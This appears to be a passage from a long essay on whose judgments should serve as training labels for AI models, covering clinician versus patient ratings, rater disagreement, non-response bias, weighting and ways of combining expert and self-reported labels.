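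Coyne's criticism of the instructions is stronger. OpenAI told raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," which left them to guess whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. If raters guess differently, the reward model learns a jumble of all three. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree, though researchers have yet to test this.

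A company can also claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control itself. Those people then appear responsible for harm they never had the power to prevent.

### Small minorities and partly factual questions

Suppose that 2% of a population uses wheelchairs, and that a chatbot's joke offends 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include 20 wheelchair users. The joke would offend 18 of them and 98 of the others, or 11.6% of the sample, so a majority vote would approve it. Recording the share of objectors instead of the majority verdict would not help much, because 11.6% looks like mild, scattered disapproval.

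Under Coyne's framework, whether the joke hurts wheelchair users is a question of fact, so developers should ask wheelchair users, and many more than 20 of them. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can see harms that outsiders miss. For this question, a varied pool of raters matters more than a proportional one.

The framework is less helpful if the raters are there to exercise authority. Coyne says that minority groups may deserve extra weight, but not how much. A common defense of majority rule among philosophers, that people who lose one vote can win others, is weak for a small group that loses every vote about how chatbots talk about it. Developers still have to choose a weight, and they can't derive it from measures of accuracy or agreement.

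Partly factual questions are easier to handle if developers can separate the factual part from the rest. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a fact, but Coyne would let the public decide whether the chatbot should answer or decline. Developers have to keep the two questions separate, because if they only asked a sample of the public which reply they preferred, the ratings would mix beliefs about the result with opinions about what chatbots should discuss, and a false answer could be rated highest.

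Splitting is harder when one rating combines a fact and a value. A doctor who calls a drug "worth trying" has estimated the chance of relief and decided how much nausea is acceptable in return. Developers can ask doctors how likely relief is and ask patients how much nausea they would accept for it, much as health economists separate a description of someone's health from the value placed on it.

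### Medical correctness

OpenAI relies on physicians for medical facts. Its HealthBench test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a scoring guide, or rubric, written by physicians. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who practice across 60 countries worked on it. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each reply meets. HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of rubric to reward a model during training.

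OpenAI compared the grader's decisions with those of clinicians and concluded that the grader agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined the 5,105 cases in which the criterion was that the reply had no factual errors. Two clinicians had judged each case, and they disagreed on 1,258 (about 25%). They called most replies accurate, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.26 based on the published counts.

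HealthBench has no source of truth beyond these clinicians' opinions. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that GPT-4.1 could have been right in as few as 66% of the cases, which would put the clinicians' accuracy at about 88%, or in as many as 100%, which would put it at about 79%. Both scenarios are deliberately extreme, but such a wide range is a good reason not to treat agreement with clinicians as proof of accuracy.

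A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of its rubric criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of real care, clinicians followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who write rubrics rely on official documents and leave out judgment they would use with a patient. The comparison is loose because some of the gap comes from clinicians who don't know the guidelines or whose training is out of date.

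They also describe a case in which following guidelines led an AI system to give worse advice than a physician. An 87-year-old woman had swollen feet, a side effect of one of her heart drugs. Her physician replaced that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical guidelines, recommended more diuretic. A rubric taken from the guidelines could reward the worse answer.

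Models now do very well on such rubrics. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on HealthBench Professional even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, but the benchmark adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. The result is good evidence that the model includes what physicians think a reply should contain. To find out whether following the advice would help patients, researchers need data on treatment outcomes, which Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use in training and testing.

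Physicians' criteria also depend on where they work. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, points out that HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. Even so, physicians and pharmacists are the best raters available for most medical claims, because patients have no comparable way to check a dose and lay readers often trust wrong medical answers.

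### Replies to people in distress

OpenAI also relied on clinicians when it changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

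The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many replies they approved. Agreement of 74% would correspond to a kappa of 0.48 if they approved half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved 80%, because chance alone would then produce 68% agreement. A reward model trained on one clinician's ratings would therefore learn some opinions that many colleagues do not share.

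A detailed rubric may help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated replies on separate qualities, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. Reliability was 0.76 with an AI judge included as an extra rater, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. But in the most common disagreement, the judge rated a reply as having a high potential for harm and the clinician rated it as best practice.

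All the raters OpenAI names are clinicians. For a later update, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI again consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about warning signs that build up over time. It used people's preferences only to check that ordinary conversations had not become worse.

There is a good case for giving experts this much control. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once in its default style, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. But the friend more often endorsed the writer's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame, while the therapist did so less often and offered other ways of seeing the situation.

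Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then looked for these behaviors in a smaller set of replies. The public's majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked. The public also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who trained on those helpfulness ratings would give the model almost no signal against endorsement.

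The experts' labels were not a reliable standard for endorsement either, since their kappa was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The study counted only the instances both experts marked, which probably left out the hardest cases. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they note that agreeing with someone can be appropriate when that person has been treated unfairly. The members of the public judged replies to strangers, so the study does not show how people in distress rate replies to themselves.

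*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that. The researchers recruited people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, but were not in crisis at the time. They turned each person's account into a short written case and gave every case to both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Later, 111 of these people each rated one model's reply to their own case.

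Of these participants, 86.5% agreed with the actions the model suggested, but only 70.6% thought the reply would have made them feel understood. That share was 63.9% among those who had experienced suicidality or self-harm, a group of only 36 people. Some participants called the replies generic or robotic. The written cases may partly explain these reactions, since participants rated their accuracy at only 3.16 out of 5. Both models are also old. No clinicians rated the same replies, so the study can't show where clinicians and participants would disagree.

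People can accept a model's advice and still feel misunderstood, which a single overall rating would hide. Experts' ratings of warmth can't replace users' own, because experts have to guess how users react. Even people who have sought help do not all react alike. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that having been in therapy affected how participants rated replies.

When a user is in distress, clinicians should judge whether a reply handles danger safely and whether it reinforces a harmful belief. People who have been through something similar should judge whether the reply would make them feel understood. If these judgments conflict in a suicidal crisis, safety should come first, because a reply that feels supportive can still leave someone in danger.

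### Offensive and demeaning speech

Whether a remark demeans disabled people depends partly on how they experience it. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, which treat disabled people as inferior, and 25 other comments. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate all 200 from 1 to 10 for toxicity and ableism. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of 7.07, while three commercial toxicity classifiers, from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 2.46.

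The gap is large, but it would probably be smaller on a random sample of comments, because the researchers had searched for comments that disabled people had already called out. A classifier's score is also not quite the same as a person's severity rating. The language models GPT-4, Claude and Llama made a different mistake, rating ableism higher than disabled people did, especially in comments that weren't ableist. A platform that used those models could remove posts in which disabled people describe their own lives.

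Outsiders can also overestimate offense. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), they gave lower toxicity ratings than members of the targeted group to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Developers therefore can't correct outsiders' ratings by adding a fixed amount, and have to ask the group concerned.

Asking the group often won't produce a single answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) had members of targeted communities judge posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. Within each community, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.06 and 0.21. Whether people would report a post depended partly on context, including whether they imagined the writer as a member of the group.

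Developers can keep these answers despite low agreement, but they need many raters. If half a community would object to a post, an estimate of that share from five randomly chosen members has a typical error of 22 percentage points. With 100 members, the error is 5 points.

A majority vote can also hide subtle harms. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, used a short story in which a blind character feels accomplished as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of the disabled participants who judged this passage called it ableist, some because it treats an ordinary task as an achievement. A majority vote would record the passage as harmless, but using the share of participants who objected, 0.33, as the label would preserve the disagreement.

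The same study gives some support for using AI to explain such problems once people have decided what counts as a problem. Disabled readers agreed equally with notes written by GPT-4o and by other disabled people. They significantly preferred the AI's notes for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human notes. This preference is about how the notes were written, so it doesn't show that the model could replace disabled people in deciding which remarks are demeaning.

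### Contested policy

Some questions have no expert answer, such as how far a chatbot should go in discussing a divisive political issue. One way the public could have a say is through Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a language model, instead of human raters, uses them to judge replies. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles.

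A set of principles lets the public settle a general question without rating thousands of replies. But a language model still has to interpret the principles, and a phrase such as "respect all cultures" can be read in many ways. Coyne points out that the model's interpretation draws on its original training text, which may not reflect what the group meant. Organizers could test this by showing participants a sample of the model's judgments and asking whether they match what the group meant.

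According to Coyne, a panel has authority only if it is representative and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. If the company can ignore any result it dislikes, the panel is closer to an opinion poll, which can still be useful if the company describes it as one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, mainly divides control between OpenAI and its users. The version OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets firm boundaries. Within them, and subject to human oversight, a model should serve what people value, and instructions are normally the best guide to what they value.

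This arrangement gives users a good deal of freedom, but people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by it have less say. If a user asks for a joke about a disabled coworker, the coworker gives the chatbot no instructions. Minimizing harm is one of the Model Spec's values, but the coworker's protection depends on how OpenAI understands harm and trains the model to avoid it.

Company control still has advantages. Coyne argues that a developer has a property interest in its product, a reputation to protect and perhaps a right to decide how its product speaks. These interests nearly settle matters of style, since nobody else has much claim to choose between a formal and a chatty tone. Company control also makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, whereas a public panel that approved the policy and a clinician who approved the reply can each blame the other.

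These arguments are weaker for decisions that affect people who never chose the product. Coyne worries about leaving such decisions to an arbitrary few and favors binding public input on politically contested questions. A company could follow that input and still be legally responsible for the results, as it is when it follows a law it did not write.

### Dividing up one reply about chronic pain

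Suppose a woman with knee osteoarthritis tells a chatbot that her knee hurts badly every day, although her doctor said the X-ray showed mild arthritis. She lists her medicines and asks how much of her painkiller she can take and whether she should have a knee replacement. The chatbot gives a daily limit, responds to her account of the pain and discusses surgery. Developers could divide the rating of this reply as follows.

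| Part of the reply | Who rates it | Question | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose accuracy | Pharmacists and physicians | Is this dose correct and safe with her other medicines? | Majority vote, with a review of the evidence if raters are split |
| Tone | Raters trained by the company | Does the reply fit the company's style guide? | Majority vote |
| Feeling believed | People with chronic pain | If you had written this message, would you feel that the reply took your pain seriously? | Share who say yes |
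| Facts about surgery | Surgeons and other clinicians, checked against patients' outcomes | Are the likely benefits and risks correct? | Majority vote, corrected where outcome data disagree |
| Help with the decision about surgery | People who have faced the same choice | Does the reply give you what you need to decide? | Share who say yes |

The dose is the simplest part because it has a factual answer that the woman can't check herself. But the raters should look beyond the official drug label, because a dose missing from it isn't always a mistake. Kaul and Khurshid note that labels don't cover off-label uses, which regulators have not approved but which account for 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields.

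The company can choose the model's tone when the options are, say, brisk and chatty. But if people with chronic pain find the company's preferred style dismissive, their ratings should count for more than the style guide, because the problem is no longer one of style.

Clinicians often rate pain lower than patients do, so they would be poor substitutes for patients in judging whether a reply makes someone feel believed. Developers could show people replies to their own accounts of their experiences, as Vowels and colleagues did. Some people find it easier to confide in a chatbot. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), a participant with experience of depression said that talking to one felt free of the judgment she worried about even with a therapist.

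A model could earn high ratings here by agreeing with everything the woman says, including a mistaken theory about the cause of her pain. Chi and colleagues' distinction between soothing and endorsing helps prevent this. A reply can take her pain seriously without agreeing that her cartilage has worn away. People with chronic pain can rate whether the reply accepts that she is in pain, while clinicians separately mark any unsupported claim about the cause.

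Replies about surgery need more than one kind of rater. Surgeons know the risks of the operation, but if only they rated whether the reply should recommend it, the model could learn their habits as well as their knowledge. In the Emory data, surgery was strongly linked to a worse X-ray grade but hardly linked to worse pain, so a model trained on surgeons' recommendations might discourage this woman from surgery because her X-ray looks mild. Outcome data can show whether patients like her benefit from the operation.

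The patient should decide whether a smaller chance of pain is worth months of recovery from an operation. Other patients can judge whether the chatbot's reply prepares her for that decision, but their own choices shouldn't be used as labels for hers. The company also has to decide whether its chatbot may recommend an operation or only explain the options. It has a strong claim to set that limit because it would be responsible for a bad recommendation.

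Developers then have to combine the ratings, and a simple average can favor a dangerous reply. Suppose one reply has the correct dose and scores 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for tone, 0.4 for feeling believed and 0.6 for its discussion of surgery. Another has a dangerous dose and scores 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on the same measures. The second reply has the higher average, 0.65 compared with 0.625. Developers can avoid this by rejecting any reply with an unsafe dose before they compare the other scores.

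Coyne acknowledges that separate ratings don't settle how much each should count, and suggests asking which of the three roles should decide that too. In this case, clinicians can say which doses are dangerous, and the company can strictly require safe doses. People with chronic pain have a better claim than the company to decide how much being believed should count in choosing among the replies that meet that requirement.

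## Collecting reports that can be trained on

Patients may be the right people to ask about their knee pain, but some will never answer. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the training target will overrepresent the patients who were easiest to reach.

### Who is missing

*Sociodemographic and Clinical Factors Associated With Response* (Sylla, Stern and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,138 American patients who had chosen a hip or knee replacement. About a year later, the researchers emailed each patient a short questionnaire on pain and function, usually up to four times. Staff then phoned nonresponders up to three times and read out the questions if necessary.

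| Patients | Answered after emails alone | Answered after emails or calls |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 82% |
| White | 33% | 82% |
| Black | 21% | 79% |
| College graduates | 38% | 86% |
| High school education or less | 23% | 77% |

The calls nearly closed the racial gap and roughly halved the gap by education. How much non-response distorts an average depends on two things:

bias = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

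All the patients had rated their pain before surgery, so their earlier scores can be used to estimate how much missing answers skew the average. Knee patients who later answered had averaged 41.0 out of 100, and those who never answered had averaged 37.5, meaning slightly more pain. About 19% never answered, and leaving them out makes the average 0.7 points too high. Following up by email alone would have made it 1.2 points too high. Both errors are small compared with the standard deviation of about 16 points. In this study, relying on email would have affected who was in the data much more than it would have affected the average.

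Other studies differ on whether non-responders are worse off. *The Effect of Age, Sex, Area Deprivation, and Living Arrangements* covers about 92,000 British knee replacements and found that non-responders came from poorer areas and had slightly worse knee scores before surgery. *The Association Between Preoperative Patient-Reported Health Status and Postoperative Survey Completion*, an Australian study, found no clinically important difference between responders and non-responders.

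Researchers sometimes use late responders as stand-ins for people who never respond. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes two studies in which late responders reported poorer outcomes. *Missingness mechanisms and generalizability of patient reported outcome measures* found early and late responders mostly alike among bowel cancer survivors, and inferred that non-responders were probably similar too. The American figures cast doubt on that inference, because knee patients who answered only after staff contact had averaged 40.6 before surgery, much closer to the email group's 41.5 than to the non-responders' 37.5.

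For a model that predicts pain from knee X-rays, what matters is whether non-responders differ in pain from responders with similar X-rays. If people with badly damaged knees answer less often, the model gets fewer examples of such knees, but the average pain reported for them can still be accurate. If people instead answer less often when they hurt more than their X-ray suggests, the model will underestimate pain in the cases it was meant to catch.

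Hindsight ratings have to be collected later, when fewer people respond. *Eligibility definitions and response rate accuracy in studies using routinely collected PROMs* cites patient registries whose response rates fall from 72% at the start to 47% after two to five years. Peters, Rutten and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with response to patient-reported outcome measures*, list language barriers, poor eyesight and other illnesses among the obstacles to responding. They suggest simpler wording, fewer questions, reminders, and having doctors discuss the answers with patients, but they found little evidence on which of these works best.

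Paid raters drop out too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) invited 3,187 online workers who had just completed a survey to do a labeling task, and only 39% finished it. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) reports that such workers also tend to use chatbots more than the public does, so people affected by chatbots they don't use are underrepresented among raters.

### Weighting and sample size

Developers can partly correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow the standard method from survey research:

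weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

In the joint replacement study, Black patients were 6.1% of all patients but 3.9% of those who answered by email alone. Weighting the email answers to match all patients would make each Black patient's answer count as about 1.6 answers.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. Half the simulated population was more likely to call a tweet offensive, but that half supplied only a third of the raters. Models trained on the unbalanced ratings classified tweets about as accurately as models trained on balanced ones, but their predicted probabilities were further from the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. Duplicating the underrepresented half's ratings corrected most of this error. The method did not help overall with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data.

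Weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble the rest of their group. It also adds no new people, so the estimate for a small group stays imprecise. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average, is

standard error = standard deviation / √n

The knee patients' pain scores a year later had a standard deviation of 22.9 points. Only 27 Black patients answered by email alone, and with that spread, their average score would have a standard error of 22.9 / √27, or 4.4 points. For the 103 who answered after emails or calls, it would be 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the calls would narrow it from roughly ±9 points to ±4.5. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 500 Black patients, regardless of the size of the other groups.

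Here, n is the number of people, not the number of reports. The Emory hospital records contain an average of 60 pain scores per patient, and some patients have hundreds. If developers train on every score, the model will mostly learn from people who visit the hospital often.

### Wording the questions

"How much did your left knee hurt on the stairs in the past week?" is a better question than "How bad is your arthritis?" Patients may answer the second by repeating what a doctor told them about the X-ray, and a model trained on their answers would partly learn to predict the radiologist's grade.

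Every self-report should cover the same period, and so should any expert label that developers plan to compare with it. Several questions are usually better than one because they reduce random error and cover more of the experience. Price and colleagues point out that Emory's single 0-to-10 rating does not distinguish constant pain from pain that comes and goes.

Longer questionnaires discourage people from responding. Peters and colleagues found that too many or overlapping questions were among the reasons patients did not respond. A developer who doubles a questionnaire's length to reduce random error may lose the patients who are most tired or ill. This would introduce a bias that, unlike random error, does not average out.

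People also need a way to say that they have no answer. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters which of two actions was better in short scenarios, and 7% of about 23,000 answers were "neutral". The researchers counted each neutral answer as half a vote for each action. That makes sense if the rater found the actions equally good, but not if the rater had no idea. Separate options for "no preference" and "can't judge" would distinguish these cases.

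### Telling opinions from guesses

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the preference data used to train language models contain many such answers. They place responses on a spectrum from no real opinion to a real preference, and illustrate it with examples of one person scoring the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

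| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a wish to complete the task | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
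| Measurement artifact | Inattention or a misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though not always a settled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose that developers test consistency in four ways: repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of two replies, or comparing answers to different items about the same value. None of these tests would reveal that two raters consistently read "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "comforting." Developers would need interviews or a comparison of how groups answer to find that out.

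The examples come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 71 of those 136 pairs the replies were not identical and could deserve different scores, so the count overstates the inconsistency. The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 with the same prompt, reply and model, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. All 44 were inconsistent, so these counts don't show how common either type is among ratings in general. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of which content people could have opinions about, and they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

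A test of how rewording affects ratings used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to have the same meaning, but raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 17% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. It is debatable whether another pair had the same meaning, because one version asked how a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, while the other asked for detailed steps.

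### The 18.6% result and sincere minorities

The study's best-known finding is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated or reworded items. They scored each rater on each topic, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the topic / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

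They split the raters at the median ratio, so "removing inconsistent raters" meant removing half of them. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% appears to add the two together (28 of 150), although only the 17 changes came from removing inconsistent raters.

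The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose one rater scores every request about self-harm at 90 and every request about finance at 10. The scores never vary within a topic, so the ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. A second rater scores harmless requests at 10 and dangerous ones at 90 in both topics. These scores vary as much within a topic as overall, so the ratio is about 1, the value expected from random answers. Yet the second rater may be the more careful one, especially since the dataset deliberately mixes harmless and dangerous requests.

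The half of the raters with lower ratios scored requests 13 points higher for harm on average than the other half, so filtering made the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of raters changes the result, but they don't show that the stricter labels are more accurate or that filtering would improve a reward model.

It is also unclear whom the filter removed. Among 97 raters, no demographic trait clearly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably did not exclude a large demographic group. But a sample of that size provides little evidence about a group with three or four members, and people can hold minority opinions without belonging to a demographic minority. Li, Mire and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings. A filtered pool could therefore look balanced by age, race and gender even after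 losing most of its lenient raters.

Filtering raters by whether they give the same answer when shown the same item again is fairer than filtering them by agreement with the majority. A wheelchair user who objects to the same joke every time passes the repeat test, though she might fail the agreement test. Before excluding anyone, developers should compare the average answers of the people they would remove with everyone else's. If the averages differ, the filter also changes the balance of opinion, and reducing those raters' weight is safer than dropping them. Pain reports need more care, because a patient who gives a lower score a week later may be in less pain.

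Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, at least 20 items later. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. But they say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, which at 5% means rating 300 items or more. Professional raters can do that many, but someone who rates 60 replies would repeat only three. Three repeats per person are enough to estimate the consistency of a group, but not of any one person in it.

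### When something depends on the answer

Patients who report severe pain may get surgery, painkillers or disability benefits sooner, while others may play down their pain for fear of losing a job. Hospitals have incentives too, because the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, scores them on how many joint replacement patients improve by a set amount. For knees, that amount is 20 points on a short version of the KOOS questionnaire, according to the *Health Policy Fellow Update* (2024) from the surgeons' association AAHKS. A hospital's results look better if patients report more pain before surgery or less afterward, and staff who help patients fill in the form could influence both reports.

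Developers can measure the effect of such incentives without accusing any patient of misreporting. They could truthfully tell a randomly chosen half of the patients that only researchers will see this questionnaire, and tell the other half that their doctor will read it. If the first group's average is 6.0 and the second's is 6.5, expecting the doctor to read the answers shifts reports by about half a point. The experiment can't show which average is closer to the truth, since patients may also understate their pain when nothing depends on it. Patients in the first group would still need a separate way to tell their doctor about severe pain.

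Existing records allow a rougher check. If an insurer starts requiring a pain score of 7 for surgery and the number of 7s jumps while the number of 6s falls, the rule has probably affected the answers. Neither method identifies which individuals exaggerate, and neither does an X-ray that shows only mild damage. Developers can instead record what depended on each answer and prefer reports with little at stake.

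### What participation costs people

Each PluriHarms participant rated 150 requests, some of them about self-harm and child abuse. In the earlier study of ableist comments, disabled people rated 200 comments, most of which demeaned people like them. Participants should be able to skip an item or stop without losing pay. But the people a slur hurts most may be the most likely to skip it, and the average rating would then understate the harm. Developers should therefore record skips as data.

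Workloads can also be very uneven. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people built the Community Alignment dataset. The typical participant completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249. A cap on conversations per person would protect participants and stop a few from dominating the target. Paying per answer makes the imbalance worse because it rewards speed. An hourly rate gives people time to think and doesn't penalize them for answering "can't judge."

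Small communities face repeated requests for reports. If 300 wheelchair users in a region are willing to take part and 12 projects a year each need 100 of them, the average person gets four requests a year. Projects could share their data if participants agree at the start, though a few hundred people's opinions would then shape many models.

Small numbers also make privacy harder to protect. Developers need to know raters' backgrounds to weight their answers. But the records list only 157 of Emory's 83,011 patients as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, so adding an age and a date of surgery could single out one person. Community Alignment's organizers told participants not to include identifying details in their answers. Developers can also store demographic data separately and publish only broad categories.

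### Linking pain scores to X-rays

Hospitals hold many X-rays with radiologists' readings because radiologists read the X-rays as part of the service and the hospital's imaging system stores both. Obermeyer says in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that X-rays paired with patients' experience of pain are much harder to find. Someone has to ask the patient, and detailed questionnaires such as KOOS are uncommon in ordinary care.

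That is changing for joint replacements. Berlin, Chopra and colleagues found that only 101 of 2,920 US hospitals voluntarily reported patients' scores in the first half of 2023 (*Low participation in voluntary period for patient-reported outcome performance measures*, 2025). Some of the others may have had scores but chosen to wait. Since July 2024, CMS has required hospitals to collect scores before and about a year after surgery from at least half of eligible patients. A hospital with $100 million a year in the relevant Medicare claims could lose about $1 million if it doesn't comply. The first mandatory deadline was in September 2026, according to Becker's Spine Review's *84% of hospitals using Force Therapeutics meet CMS requirements*.

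A mandate may not keep the data complete. *The hidden cost of patient feedback* reports that in the UK's National Health Service, which has collected such scores since 2009, the share of complete, linked questionnaires fell from 67% in 2014 to 27% in 2023. The new American data also cover only people who had surgery, so a model trained on them would learn nothing from patients who didn't get an operation because their X-rays looked mild. The knee pain model was meant to help those patients.

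Linking X-rays to pain scores took a lot of work at Emory. Price and colleagues matched them by patient number and disguised the dates while keeping events in order. Staff had typed the location of the pain as free text, so the researchers wrote rules to select scores that were clearly about the knee and exclude vague entries such as "lower extremity". The image records often listed pictures of one knee as showing both, or the reverse, and the recorded view was often missing or wrong. The researchers therefore labeled 6,000 images by hand and trained a model to classify the rest. Without that step, a training set could pair an image of only the left knee with pain in the right one.

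### A minimal protocol

The steps below are a reasonable minimum for a hospital that wants to train a model on reports of knee pain and for a developer who wants ratings of chatbot replies.

| Step | Knee pain | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whom to include | Everyone who has a knee X-ray | Everyone the replies could affect, including people who don't use chatbots |
| Set a minimum for each group | 100 people for an average within about 4.5 points, 500 for within 2 | 100 people for a share within about 10 percentage points |
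| Ask | On the day of the X-ray, about each knee over the past week | About one quality at a time, with "no preference" and "can't judge" as separate answers |
| Check consistency | Repeat one question in the same sitting | Repeat about 5% of items, at least 20 items apart |
| Follow up | Send emails, then have someone outside the treatment team call | Send reminders, then recruit more people from groups that fall short |
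| Limit the burden | Use the shortest questionnaire that is reliable enough | Cap the number of items and pay in full for skipped ones |
| Store with each answer | Patient number, knee, date, method of contact and what depended on the answer | Rater number, date, wording, skipped items and how the rater was paid |
| Check before training | Compare the X-rays of people who answered and people who didn't, then weight | Compare average answers before and after any filtering |

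## Training on both sources and checking the model against each

A hospital that collects pain reports will usually also have radiologists' grades for the same knees, so developers can train on both. The table lists the five main ways to do this. S is the self-report, E is the expert label, and "loss" is how far the model's prediction is from a label.

| Method | What it needs | What training minimizes | When it fails |
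|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Both labels for each case, on one scale | Loss against w × E + (1 − w) × S | One source is biased for a group |
| Correction | Expert labels for every case, self-reports for a small sample | Expert loss on all cases, plus the average difference between the two losses in the sample | The sample is unrepresentative, or has too few people from a group |
| Auxiliary task | Self-reports for most cases, expert labels for some | Loss against S + λ × loss against E | λ is so large that the model mostly learns what experts look for |
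| Separate outputs | Enough labels from each source, not necessarily for the same cases | Each output's loss against its own source | One source has too few labels, or developers merge the outputs carelessly |
| Models of individual raters | Each rater's identity and a number of their labels | Loss against each rater's own label | The people affected are not among the raters |

### Averaging the two labels

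In the earlier two-source example, the expert's pain ratings had random errors of 1 point but were 1 point too low for one group, while the patients' ratings had random errors of 2 points and no bias. A common rule weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its random errors. That gives 1 for the expert and 1/4 for the self-report, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. For an average over n members of the under-rated group,

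mean squared error = (0.8 × 1)² + (0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4) / n = 0.64 + 0.8 / n

| Number of patients averaged | Expert | Self-reports | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

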